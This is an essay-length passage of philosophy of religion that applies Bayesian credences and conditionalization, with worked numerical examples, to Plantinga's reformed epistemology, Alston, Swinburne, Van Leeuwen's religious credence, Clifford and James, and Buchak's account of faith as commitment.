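Plantinga is answering philosophers who call belief in God irrational unless the believer has sufficient evidence. They usually rely on classical foundationalism, which in its modern form counts a belief as properly basic only if it is self-evident or the person could not be wrong about it. Plantinga objects that the theory does not meet its own standard, since it is neither self-evident nor immune to error, and nobody has derived it from beliefs that are. It would also make ordinary memory beliefs irrational, such as the belief that one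 had breakfast.

Basic beliefs still have grounds. Someone who looks at a tree has an experience that justifies her in believing that she sees a tree, although she does not infer the belief from the experience. Plantinga thinks that guilt, gratitude, danger or the sight of the night sky can ground beliefs about God in the same way. Strictly, the properly basic beliefs are specific ones, such as "God forgives me", which entail that God exists. The probability axioms therefore require a person's credence that God exists to be at least as high as her credence that God forgives her.

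### Warrant

Plantinga later built a theory of knowledge around this idea. He uses "warrant" for whatever must be added to a true belief, in sufficient quantity, to make it knowledge. A pessimist who expects the stock market to fall tomorrow, for no reason, does not know that it will, even if it does. According to *Warrant*, a part of Plantinga's *Warranted Christian Belief*, a belief has warrant only if

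- the person's faculties are working properly when they produce it;
- they are working in the kind of environment that suits them;
- their design aims at true belief, and not, say, at comfort or survival;
- the design is a good one, so that beliefs formed in this way are very likely to be true.

The "design" may come from God or from evolution. Plantinga borrows from John Calvin the idea of a *sensus divinitatis*, a natural capacity for forming beliefs about God. He does not try to prove that God exists, but argues that if God exists, people very probably have some such capacity and belief in God very probably has warrant.

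A woman with credence 0.3 in theism can accept all of this and stay at 0.3. She will think that belief in God probably amounts to knowledge if God exists and does not if there is no God. Since nobody can know a falsehood, her credence that believers know that God exists can't be higher than her credence that God exists.

### Alston's charge of a double standard

William Alston, an American philosopher who worked along similar lines, defended religious experience in his 1991 book *Perceiving God*. Critics often object that people have no independent proof that experiences of God are reliable, and Alston replied that nobody has such proof for the senses either. We can check our eyesight by touching things or reading instruments, but those checks also rely on the senses. He argued that demanding proof in one case but not the other is a double standard.

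Critics also object that other people cannot confirm an experience of God the way they can confirm that there is a tree outside. Alston called this objection "imperialism", because it judges one source of belief by the tests for another. We do not dismiss reports of headaches, even though nobody can confirm another person's headache by looking. Religious communities have their own tests, such as whether an experience agrees with scripture and whether it makes the person kinder.

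One of the two replies asks for equal treatment and the other for separate treatment. They are compatible if Alston means that the general standard should be the same while the particular checks may differ. His charge of a double standard is then an appeal to uniform epistemology, and it is a fair one. A Bayesian does not need proof that the senses are reliable, so she cannot demand it for religious experience. In both cases she asks how much more probable the experience is if the belief is true than if it is false. For trees this factor is very large, because people rarely seem to see a tree where there is none, and they find out when they are mistaken. For God it is much harder to estimate, and the conflicts between religions show that some experiences mislead people about God.

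### Where a credence starts

Bayesians do not require every credence to rest on an argument. In Jeffrey's example, seeing a cloth by candlelight directly changes a person's credences about its color, without giving her a premise to reason from. Similarly, a woman who feels forgiven may arrive at a credence of 0.9 that God exists without inferring it from anything. This explains how she got her credence, but not how she should update it when she learns something new.

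Plantinga agrees that basic beliefs are open to challenge. In *Son of Great Pumpkin?*, another part of the same book, he imagines a friend who says he spent the summer in the Grand Tetons. Plantinga believes him without argument. Then the friend's wife says that they went to the Wind Rivers, which her husband always confuses with the Tetons, and the friend himself talks at length about a peak in the Wind Rivers. Plantinga gives up the belief and says that belief in God is no more immune to argument than this one.

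Plantinga rejects the Bayesian rules on general grounds which, if correct, would exempt forecasters as well as religious believers. His chapter *Bayesian Coherentism and Rationality* (1993) distinguishes several kinds of rationality and argues that none of them requires a person's credences to obey the probability axioms. He adds that conditionalization is neither a sensible ideal for human beings nor a requirement of reason.

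### The missing letter

Plantinga uses "defeater" for a belief that makes it irrational to keep holding another belief, or to hold it as firmly. Philip Quinn argued that educated adults know of serious defeaters for belief in God, including the amount of suffering in the world and Freud's and Marx's theories of religion's origin. He thought they may therefore keep believing without argument only if they have even better reasons to think each defeater false.

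Plantinga (1986), in *Intellectual Sophistication and Basic Belief in God*, replies with a story in which he tries to bribe a colleague to recommend him for a fellowship, and the colleague sends the incriminating letter to the head of the department. The letter disappears. Plantinga had a motive and an opportunity, he has done such things before, and a normally reliable colleague claims to have seen him slipping into the office. His colleagues reasonably conclude that he took it. But he clearly remembers spending the whole afternoon alone in the woods. He knows everything they know and has no evidence of his innocence except this memory, yet he is still rational to believe that he is innocent. His belief has more warrant than the case against him, so it defeats that case without further support. Plantinga calls such a belief an "intrinsic defeater-defeater", and thinks that belief in God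 can be one. He gives the example of Moses, who heard God speak from the burning bush and would have had little reason to doubt it because of a passing Freudian's theory about wish-fulfilment.

The story is convincing, and the ordinary rules explain why. Suppose Plantinga's colleagues begin with a credence of 0.1 that he would steal the letter, and the evidence against him is 100 times as likely if he stole it. Their credence in his guilt rises to about 0.92. Plantinga also has his memory as evidence. Suppose a memory this clear is 10,000 times as likely if he was in the woods as if he was stealing the letter. His credence in his innocence should then be about 0.999.

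Even so, his credence in his innocence should have been about 0.99999 before he heard the evidence against him, so his doubt has grown a hundredfold, though it is still small. If the letter then turned up in his pocket and his fingerprints on the file, and each discovery were also 100 times as likely if he was guilty as if he was innocent, his credence in his innocence should fall to about 0.08. In a later version of the story, Plantinga grants that with enough evidence of this kind he might have to conclude that he was misremembering.

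The idea of an intrinsic defeater-defeater is not an exemption if it means that strong grounds can outweigh an objection, but it becomes one if the believer concludes that the objection should not lower her credence at all. In the story, the memory outweighs the evidence and produces the belief, so Plantinga would be counting the memory twice if he counted the belief as a further reason. His theory of warrant makes this mistake tempting, because it says that the more firmly a person holds a warranted belief, the more warrant it has. A believer who became more fervent without any new experience might then think she had a better answer to the problem of suffering.

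Plantinga also thinks a believer can set aside an argument against God if she learns that experts are evenly divided about whether it works. This seems too generous. Suppose her credence in God would be 0.95 if she were sure the argument failed and 0.5 if she were sure it succeeded. If she thinks the two equally likely, her credence should be 0.725.

His reply to Freud is better. He points out that a theory about why people believe in God is not evidence that there is no God. But such a theory can weaken evidence that there is one. Suppose a man begins with a credence of 0.2 in God and has an experience that he thinks is 20 times as likely if God exists. His credence rises to 0.83. If a psychologist then persuades him that such experiences are common without God, and that his was only twice as likely if God exists, his credence should be 0.33.

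### The principle of credulity

Richard Swinburne agrees that religious experience can justify belief, but puts it into a Bayesian argument. His principle of credulity is that, in the absence of special considerations, if it seems to a person that something is present, it probably is. His principle of testimony is that other people's experiences are probably as they report them. Neither principle is specific to religion, and Jäger (2017), in *Religious Experience and the Probability of Theism*, notes that philosophers such as James Pryor and Michael Huemer accept similar principles without aiming to defend theism.

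Swinburne first estimates how probable God's existence is on all the evidence other than religious experience, such as the existence and order of the universe. He thinks that religious experience will make God's existence more probable than not unless this initial probability is very low. Jäger reports Winfried Löffler's difficulty that the initial probability may already be close to 1. If the prior probability of God's existence is 0.01, the probability of the other evidence given that God exists is 0.01, and the probability that this evidence holds and there is no God is one in a million, then God's existence has a probability of 0.99 before anyone considers religious experience. These figures fit what Swinburne says about the relative sizes of the probabilities. In the second edition of his book, Swinburne sets the initial probability at about one half, but Jäger finds no independent argument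 for that.

Jäger's own objection adapts one that Roger White made about ordinary perception. Let N be the hypothesis that there is no God and that the physical universe explains everything, including religious experiences. Let E be the fact that a person has had an experience that seems to be of God. Jäger argues that because N explains E, E raises the probability of N and lowers the probability of not-N. Theism entails not-N, so

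P(G | E) ≤ P(not-N | E) < P(not-N).

The experience cannot raise her credence in God above her prior credence that N is false. So her credence in God can end above 0.5 only if she already thought N improbable.

The weak point is the claim that E raises the probability of N. A hypothesis can explain a fact and still become less probable if a rival makes the fact more probable. A cold explains a cough, but a cough that lasts two months makes a cold less likely. Suppose a woman starts with credences of 0.3 in God, 0.6 in N and 0.1 in other possibilities, and thinks her experience five times as likely if God exists as on either alternative. Her credence in N falls to 0.27 and her credence in God rises to 0.68. This exceeds her earlier credence of 0.4 that N was false, so Jäger's limit does not hold.

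The objection does succeed against a narrower hypothesis, that there is no God *and* her brain has produced exactly this experience. This hypothesis entails E, so the experience cannot make it less probable. In White's example, a person cannot learn just by looking at her hands that they are not perfect fakes. She has to find fakes improbable already. The same applies to belief in God, but counterfeit religious experiences are less far-fetched than fake hands, since fasting, grief, drugs and some epileptic seizures can bring on religious experiences.

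### One experience and three religions

An experience may be good evidence for God without being evidence for one religion over another. Suppose a woman has the credences in the second column below and suddenly feels that a loving presence surrounds her. She thinks such an experience has a probability of 0.3 if any of the three religions is true and 0.05 if naturalism is true.

| Hypothesis | Credence before | Probability of the experience | Credence after |
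|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | 0.12 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Islam | 0.06 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| A theistic form of Hinduism | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Naturalism | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

Her credence that one of the religions is true rises from 0.2 to 0.6, but she still thinks Christianity twice as probable as Islam and six times as probable as Hinduism. Her own likelihoods therefore don't support the claim that the experience confirmed Christianity in particular.

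She might answer that she felt the presence of Jesus. This would favour Christianity if the experience is less likely given Islam or Hinduism than given Christianity. But if she grew up among Christians, she would probably have understood any loving presence as Jesus, whichever religion is true. To distinguish the religions, she would need an experience that her upbringing doesn't explain, such as a vision of Krishna in a village that had never heard of him.

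Meierding (1998), in *The Consensus Gentium Argument*, revives the ancient argument that God must exist because most people think so. He compares four hypotheses: an all-powerful, all-knowing and benevolent God; a God who is all-powerful and all-knowing but not benevolent; limited gods; and no personal gods. He argues that whatever would lead people to believe in God if there were no God would probably still operate if there were one, and God might add further causes. Majority belief is therefore more likely if God exists, and the hypothesis that makes it most likely must become more probable. But the evidence also includes the billions of people who do not believe, and an all-powerful God who wanted to be known could presumably have reached more of them.

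### The Great Pumpkin

In the comic strip *Peanuts*, Linus believes that the Great Pumpkin rises every Halloween from the most sincere pumpkin patch. Plantinga's critics asked why that belief could not be properly basic if belief in God is. He replied that rejecting one test for properly basic beliefs does not commit him to accepting every candidate. In his view, people should work out a test from clear examples, and Christians need not choose the same examples as atheists.

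Michael Martin pressed the point further, arguing that if Christians can legitimately claim that their belief is properly basic, philosophers in a community that believes in voodoo can claim the same for theirs. Plantinga answered that the two claims need not be equally warranted. If Christianity is true, Christian belief probably came from faculties that God designed. If voodoo began in confusion or fear, nobody who learned it from others has warrant for it. He conceded that followers of Judaism, Islam and some forms of Hinduism and Buddhism could probably make the same defence. Aijaz (2023), in *The ‘Diderot Objection’ to Plantinga's Reformed Epistemology*, argues that Muslims can adopt Plantinga's account with minor changes, just as Diderot said an imam could adopt Pascal's wager, and that this gives Christians a reason to doubt that their belief is well grounded.

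Uniform epistemology answers the Great Pumpkin objection differently. Linus may start with a credence of 0.99 without any argument. The rules do not imply that this is too high, which is a real limitation, but they do require him to update it. Suppose he thinks that, if the Pumpkin exists, he has an even chance of seeing it each Halloween, independently of other years. His credence should then fall to about 0.44 after seven Halloweens without a sighting and 0.09 after ten.

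The existence of other religions is evidence too. In *Pluralism*, Plantinga asks whether a Christian has a defeater for her belief if she knows that intelligent and devout people hold other religions and has no argument that would persuade them. Suppose that four equally large communities hold incompatible doctrines, each from inner conviction. Such conviction is then right at most a quarter of the time, so someone who knows nothing else about a doctrine should have a credence of at most 0.25 in it. A believer who is much more confident needs a relevant difference between her community and the others. The difference can't merely be that her own doctrine seems true to her, since members of the other three can say the same.

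Alston admitted that religious diversity weakens the justification for Christian belief, but thought that enough remained. He imagined cultures that perceive the physical world in different ways, with no neutral way to decide which is right, and argued that each would do best to keep the one it had mastered. That seems sensible as practical advice, but it gives nobody a reason to be confident that the other cultures are wrong. John Hick objected that Alston had made Christianity the sole exception to a general rule that religious experience is unreliable.

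### Can belief be irrational if God exists?

Plantinga (2001), in *Rationality and public evidence*, claims that every plausible objection to the rationality of Christian belief depends on its being false. Freud can call it an illusion only by assuming that God did not give people the capacity for it. Chan and Standefer (2025), in *Should atheists be worried about modal Calvinist epistemology?*, examine the conditional behind this claim, which they call modal Calvinism: if God exists, belief in God is rationally compelling all over the world, and nobody has a rational basis for unbelief. An atheist can accept this conditional, but it seems to rule out any argument that belief in God would be irrational even if God existed.

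Chan and Standefer reply that there clearly are reasonable unbelievers. If the conditional holds necessarily, then God does not exist, a conclusion atheists can accept. If it holds only probably, then our world would be an unusual one for God to have made, and belief might be irrational in it even though God exists.

In Bayesian terms, the conditional gives atheists new evidence. Suppose someone begins with a credence of 0.5 in God, and thinks the probability that there are reasonable unbelievers is 0.05 if God exists and 1 if not. Once she accepts that there are some, her credence in God should fall to about 0.05. Plantinga avoids this result by following Calvin, who attributed unbelief to sin and self-deception. This is a claim about actual people, and Chan and Standefer think that history and sociology count heavily against it. They mention, for instance, that most people learn of God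 only from the culture around them, and that many thoughtful believers struggle to find reasonable grounds for their faith.

Bertrand Russell reportedly said that if he met God after his death, he would tell him, "Not enough evidence, God!" Chan and Standefer argue that he could have been rational all along. By the Bayesian rules, too, whether a credence is rational depends on the person's evidence and other credences, not on whether God exists. If Russell's evidence supported a low credence, he was right to have one. If he then met God, he would have new evidence and should change his mind.

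## Faith as commitment, and religious belief as something other than factual belief

Few believers talk about God as though their credence rose and fell with the evidence. The economist Tyler Cowen complained about this in a 2017 post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, explaining why he does not believe in God. He had never met a believer who admitted to being unsure but gave Lutheranism a probability of .018 and its nearest rival .014, "so call me Lutheran". This made him suspect that believers use belief for psychological and social purposes.

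Cowen's Lutheran would be unusual but coherent. She thinks Lutheranism is false with probability .982, but chooses it because she considers every alternative even less likely. She could still be a fairly confident Christian, since she might have a credence of 0.6 that God raised Jesus and only .018 that Lutherans are right about the resurrection, the sacraments and everything else. Believers may not put numbers on their beliefs, but this is weak evidence that they lack degrees of confidence. People don't usually put a number on their friends' honesty either, though they trust some friends more than others.

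Gelman, who uses statistical models in a way that resembles some religious belief, also compared religion to nationality. Being an American does not involve assigning a probability to "Americanism is true". People mostly keep the religion they grew up with, and someone may change churches because she likes the people at another one. She could estimate the probability that a religion is the best one *for her*, but that differs from the probability that its doctrines are true.

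Some of Gelman's readers objected that Christianity makes historical claims. He accepted that Lutherans believe Jesus rose from the dead, but doubted that doctrine is what separates most Lutherans from Methodists or Catholics. He is probably right, but his comparison works better for choosing a denomination than for believing in the resurrection. One reader described himself as roughly 70–80% atheist and 20–30% religious, and much more confident of Christianity than of Scientology. So some people have the credences Cowen was looking for.

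The comparison with nationality leaves open what religious people are doing when they say they believe. They may not be making factual claims, or they may be making factual claims but holding some attitude towards them other than ordinary belief. In either case, there might be no credence for the Bayesian rules to govern. But if they believe the claims in the ordinary way and also make a commitment, the rules still apply to the belief.

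### Religious sentences that state no facts

In a 1955 lecture, the Cambridge philosopher R. B. Braithwaite argued that religious assertions declare an intention to live in a certain way. A Christian who says that God is love announces that she will try to live lovingly. A Buddhist may have much the same intention but connects it with different stories. Braithwaite thought that the stories help people carry out their intentions whether or not they believe them, as *The Pilgrim's Progress* has helped many Christians who know it is fiction.

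Ludwig Wittgenstein, in lectures of 1938, denied that someone who believes in a Last Judgement is predicting an event as a weather forecaster would. He thought that the belief shows in how the person lives, and that good evidence for it would "destroy the whole business". D. Z. Phillips developed this approach, arguing that philosophers misunderstand belief in God when they treat it as a hypothesis. He held that believers who pray for something are telling God how strongly they desire it more than they are trying to bring it about. Phillips did not accept that this view reduced religion to feelings or intentions.

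These accounts describe some religious practices well. *The depth and limits of imaginative immersion in religious cognition* (2026) cites Wittgenstein's example of kissing a picture of someone you love, which nobody does to affect the person pictured. In parts of eastern and southern Europe, people take food to the graves of relatives, and the paper interprets this as an expression of grief, not as a sign that they expect the dead to eat it. Expressing grief this way doesn't require any credence that the dead get hungry.

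Braithwaite's Christian breaks no Bayesian rule, since she makes no claim that could have a probability. But she also cannot say that atheists are mistaken, or that her faith makes it more likely that she will see her dead husband again.

Many believers would refuse to give up the factual claims in their faith. One of Gelman's readers quoted Paul's first letter to the Corinthians, which says that if Christ did not rise, Christian preaching is vain and Christians are "of all men most miserable". Anyone who agrees with Paul is making a claim about an event at a particular time and place. Harold Camping's followers also expected something to happen on a date they could name. Braithwaite could recommend that such people reinterpret their faith, but he would not be describing the faith they have. Someone who says "Christ is risen" on Easter morning may be expressing joy and also asserting that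 an event took place, and only the assertion has a probability.

### "Think" and "believe"

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen accepts that religious sentences make factual claims, but he argues that believers typically don't hold those claims as factual beliefs. On his account, people rely on a factual belief in every situation and drop it when the evidence goes against it. He calls the religious attitude "religious credence", though it is not a degree of belief and has no numerical value. It expresses a person's identity and group membership, depends more on the setting, and yields less readily to evidence. In his view, it resembles a serious form of imagination that a group shares.

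One of his examples is the Dorze people of Ethiopia, who guard their livestock on fast days even though they say that leopards keep the fasts of the Orthodox Church. He also points out that believers in an all-powerful God mostly pray for things that might happen anyway.

Van Leeuwen and his colleagues have looked for signs that ordinary people recognise the distinction. Heiphetz, Landers and Van Leeuwen, in *Does “Think” Mean the Same Thing as “Believe”?*, searched a collection of over 520 million words of American English. Forms of "think" were about six times as common as forms of "believe", but "believe" came shortly before the phrase "that God is" 47 times and "think" only 13 times.

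They then asked American adults to complete sentences such as "Zane ___ that Jesus turned water into wine" and "Nick ___ that cassiterite is the chief source of tin". People also read short stories that led to the same final claim in a religious or a non-religious setting. For example, Terry and Kerry both hold that aspirin is not a cure, but Terry refuses it because her church teaches that prayer cures illness, whereas Kerry refuses it because it has never helped her headaches.

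| Task | Participants | "Believe" in religious cases | "Believe" in factual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose "think" or "believe" | 75 | 89% | 18% |
| Fill in any word | 80 | 51% | 8% |
| Choose a word to end a matched story | 69 | 74% | 38% |

The last task is the most informative because it changes the setting but keeps the claim the same. But Kerry relies on her own experience and Terry on what her church teaches, so the choice of word might reflect where the belief came from.

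Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann, in *To Believe Is Not to Think* (2021), dealt with this by having Kerry learn from a medical school that aspirin is not a cure. They ran similar tasks in local languages in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu, with more than 300 people in each of three studies. When the sentences themselves were religious or factual, people in all five countries used the local counterpart of "believe" more often for the religious ones. With matched stories, the overall effect was about half as large, and rural Ghana showed no significant difference. The researchers suggest that people there, who often talk about the supernatural, may think about it more matter-of-factly. If so, the special attitude does not accompany religious belief everywhere.

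Uncertainty does not seem to explain the choice of words, since people did not use "believe" more for obscure facts than for famous ones. Nor did they use it to signal disagreement, because devout Christians in Ghana and Vanuatu used it even more for claims of their own religion. But all these studies concern how people describe beliefs, and none tested whether religious beliefs respond to evidence. Heiphetz and her colleagues acknowledge that someone could accept their findings about language and still reject the theory that there are two attitudes.

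Later experiments bear directly on Cowen's complaint. Vesga, Van Leeuwen and Lombrozo (2025), in *Evidence for Multiple Kinds of Belief in Theory of Mind*, gave American adults a set of stories. In one, Adam hears a rumour that his old friend John stole money from a charity. The story had two versions, and in both Adam holds that John is innocent. In the first, he would accept John's guilt if he saw strong evidence. In the second, he wants to be loyal and would have trouble accepting it whatever the evidence. Other stories concerned religious faith, a teacher's hopes for her students and a person's sense of identity.

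People were less likely to think it natural to give a character's belief a probability when the character held it out of loyalty, faith or a similar motive, even after the researchers controlled for how certain the character seemed. However, most people preferred the plain yes-or-no description overall, so the reluctance to use numbers is not confined to religion.

In a second study, two people tell a survey company that there is alien life on earth. One simply says so, and the other says there is a 98% chance. Participants thought the second person was more likely to change their mind if the evidence pointed against the belief. Participants apparently take a number as a sign that someone is open to correction, which may be why a believer would avoid giving one. Vesga and colleagues add that a person who reports a belief without a probability may still have one.

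### Is there really a second attitude?

In *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs* (2017), the philosopher Levy surveys evidence that the dependence on context Van Leeuwen finds in religious belief also occurs in factual belief. According to Van Leeuwen's *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, Levy holds that both kinds of belief shift with how intuitive an idea is and how easily it comes to mind. In *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* (2024), Levy argues that in many cases, though far from all, believers' odd behaviour comes from *what* they believe. Someone who believes that God could cure her but rarely intervenes will pray for strength and see a doctor, and she may hold this belief in exactly the way she holds beliefs about medicine.

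*The depth and limits of imaginative immersion in religious cognition* raises further objections to Van Leeuwen's view. If believers are mostly imagining, those who sincerely say that God exists are either putting on a performance or confusing imagination with belief. Group loyalty also does not explain converts who lose their families, or people who pray in private for strangers. The paper also objects that Van Leeuwen generalises too quickly from marginal claims to central ones, since a Dorze herder may not believe that leopards fast but may well believe in God.

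These objections seem strong to me against the claim that the imaginative attitude is *typical*, but some believers surely have it towards some doctrines. Suppose Fred has it towards the claim that Jesus was born in Bethlehem. The attitude has no numerical value, so it can't be updated. But if historians found a reliable record that placed the birth in Nazareth, Fred might be surprised, and how surprised he would be depends on his credence in the claim. That credence should obey the usual rules, whatever other attitude he has towards the claim. The herder breaks no rule either, because he has a very low credence that leopards fast and acts on that credence.

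The attitude could not justify exempting claims about God from updating in any case, because people can take it towards any claim. Van Leeuwen (2026), in *The wide angle*, says that political polarisation over climate change arises partly because people treat claims they should judge by evidence as marks of identity. If holding a claim in this way excused people from updating on evidence, it would excuse them from updating on temperature records too.

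### Clifford and James

Some defenders of faith accept that religious claims are factual and that believers believe them, but deny that belief requires sufficient evidence. They are answering the English mathematician W. K. Clifford, who argued in "The Ethics of Belief" (1877) that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner doubts its condition, but talks himself out of his doubts by remembering its past voyages and trusting in Providence. The ship sinks, but Clifford held that the owner would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely, because he had no right to his confidence.

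In Bayesian terms, the shipowner's fault was that he kept a high credence in a safe voyage because it suited him, despite learning things that made one less probable. Clifford's general rule is harder to translate, since no particular credence marks the point at which evidence becomes "sufficient". Someone with slight evidence for a claim can have a credence slightly above her prior.

The American philosopher William James replied to Clifford in "The Will to Believe" (1896). He argued that we may let our passions decide what we believe when the evidence cannot, provided that the choice is live, forced and momentous. A choice is live if both options appeal to us, and forced if we cannot avoid making it. James thought that religion was often such a choice, because a person who waits for proof misses whatever good religion offers as surely as one who rejects it. He also treated believing truths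 and avoiding errors as separate aims, and did not think everyone had to share Clifford's greater concern for avoiding errors.

The two aims are easy to put into numbers. Suppose that a true belief is worth T to a person, a false one costs her F, and having no belief either way is worth 0. If her credence in a proposition is p, then believing it has an expected value of pT − (1 − p)F. This is above 0 when

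p > F / (T + F).

Someone for whom an error is 19 times as bad as a truth is good should believe only when her credence is above 0.95. Someone who weighs the two equally should believe when it is above 0.5. If both have a credence of 0.6 that God exists, only the second will call herself a believer, but they agree about the evidence, and neither has a reason to change her credence. To believe at a credence of 0.018, Cowen's Lutheran would have to value being right roughly 55 times as much as avoiding error.

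On this reading, James's view is consistent with conditionalization. It would conflict if he allowed a person to raise her credence from 0.6 to 0.95 because it would be good to be sure, much as Pascal's advice to go to mass conflicts with conditionalization when following it changes a credence without evidence. Some of James's remarks about confidence suggest that he does allow this. He mentions cases in which confidence helps make itself true, as when a person wins a friend by trusting that the other already likes him. But God's existence is not such a case.

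A person's actions also depend on the stakes. Jacob, an atheist who blogs about putting numbers on things, gives the God of the Old Testament a probability of one in a million. He would multiply this by 100 if he saw a bush that burned without being consumed. After three independent miracles his credence would be only about one half, but he would live a life of humble devotion. He quotes the medieval rabbi Moses Maimonides, who thought that people who believe because of wonders have shortcomings in their commitment, since a wonder may be a trick. Jacob agrees that a miracle cannot make anyone certain, but does not consider uncertainty a shortcoming.

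### Buchak on faith as a refusal to look further

Lara Buchak has given a precise account of faith as commitment, beginning with her 2012 paper "Can It Be Rational to Have Faith?" On her view, people who have faith in a proposition take a risk on it by choosing an act that is better than the alternative if the proposition is true and worse if it is false. They also prefer to commit to the act without first looking for more evidence. A husband who has faith in his wife, for example, does not hire a private detective to find out whether she is having an affair.

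Suppose that Clare, who has a credence of 0.9 that God exists, is deciding whether to become a nun. Taking vows is worth 10 to her if God exists and 0 if not, and ordinary life is worth 5 either way. A friend offers to lend her a scholarly book on the origins of Christianity. She thinks the book has a 0.1 probability of damaging her faith if God exists, and a 0.6 probability if not. A damaging book would lower her credence to 0.6. Suppose she would then decide against taking vows.

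| What is true | Probability | Value of taking vows now | Value of reading first |
|---|---|---|---|
| God exists, book harmless | 0.81 | 10 | 10 |
| God exists, book damaging | 0.09 | 10 | 5 |
| No God, book harmless | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| No God, book damaging | 0.06 | 0 | 5 |

If Clare maximises expected value, the book is useless to her. Even at a credence of 0.6, taking vows is worth 6 and ordinary life only 5, so she would take vows whatever she read in it, and the supposition that she would decide against them is false. Reading it would do her no harm either. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that people who maximise expected value and conditionalize never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before they decide. For them, faith in Buchak's sense can be better than inquiry only if looking has a drawback, such as missing the last chance to join.

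Buchak thinks that a rational person may also be averse to risk, and give less weight to good outcomes that she might not get. On one such rule, the person starts from the worst possible outcome and multiplies each possible improvement by the *square* of the probability of getting at least that much. Taking vows now is then worth 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 to Clare. After a damaging book, taking vows would be worth 10 × 0.6² = 3.6, so she really would choose ordinary life. If she reads first, she will get at least 5 with probability 0.96 and 10 with probability 0.81, which makes that plan worth

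5 × 0.96² + 5 × 0.81² ≈ 7.9.

She therefore does better, by her own standards, to take vows without reading the book. If God exists, the book could mislead her into giving up the life she would have wanted.

The result depends on how good the evidence is. If the book had a 0.02 probability of being damaging given that God exists and a 0.9 probability given that God does not, reading it first would be worth about 8.8, and Clare should read it. So Buchak's argument does not protect faith from every inquiry, and it is weakest when an inquiry would be most informative.

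Critics can object that a theory must be wrong if it tells people to turn down free information. Clare would even give up something of value to avoid the book, which looks like the shipowner's attitude to a survey of his ship. Buchak's defenders can answer that the shipowner was risking other people's lives and already had the evidence against his belief. This reply seems right, but it doesn't settle the dispute about attitudes to risk, which has nothing to do with religion.

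Clare's refusal to read the book does not violate conditionalization, which is a rule about how to respond to what one learns, not how much to learn. If she reads it by accident and it is damaging, her credence has to fall to 0.6. She also cannot treat the lack of damaging evidence as evidence for God if she has deliberately avoided it.

### Keeping a commitment under doubt

Suppose Clare has taken her vows when she comes across the damaging book. Her attitude to risk now favours leaving, although when she decided, she preferred to commit herself whatever she later learned. Buchak argues in later work that faith includes keeping a commitment through counter-evidence of this kind, and that this can be rational because it carries out the plan the person thought best. Many people think of marriage and long research projects in the same way. Clare's credence would still be 0.6, and if further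 evidence lowered it to 0.05, she would need a different reason to stay.

*The depth and limits of imaginative immersion in religious cognition* offers a similar picture of faith with doubt. It describes an artist who keeps working in obscurity, and a parent of a missing child who no longer believes the child is alive but keeps searching because so much is at stake. Both act without certainty, but neither is pretending. The paper proposes that religious people have varying degrees of "epistemic openness" to a claim, from 0 for something they treat as fiction to nearly 1 for something they firmly believe. A believer may be very open to God's existence but hardly open at all to the talking donkey in the Book of Numbers.

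Epistemic openness behaves much like a credence, although the paper presents it as an alternative to ordinary belief. In the paper's example of a convert, her openness to the resurrection rises as she reads arguments for it and has experiences of her own. Openness also usually fits the probability axioms. In the story of the talking donkey, God gives the donkey its voice, so nobody should be more confident of the story than of God's existence.

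The paper also describes fanatics, whose confidence is unstable and who silence their doubts by immersing themselves in ritual and stories. Their faith does conflict with conditionalization, because a fanatic who learns something that makes her religion less probable and then uses ritual to restore her confidence is treating the ritual as if it were evidence. The parent who keeps searching doesn't need to do this, because she can admit that the child is probably dead and still go out to look.
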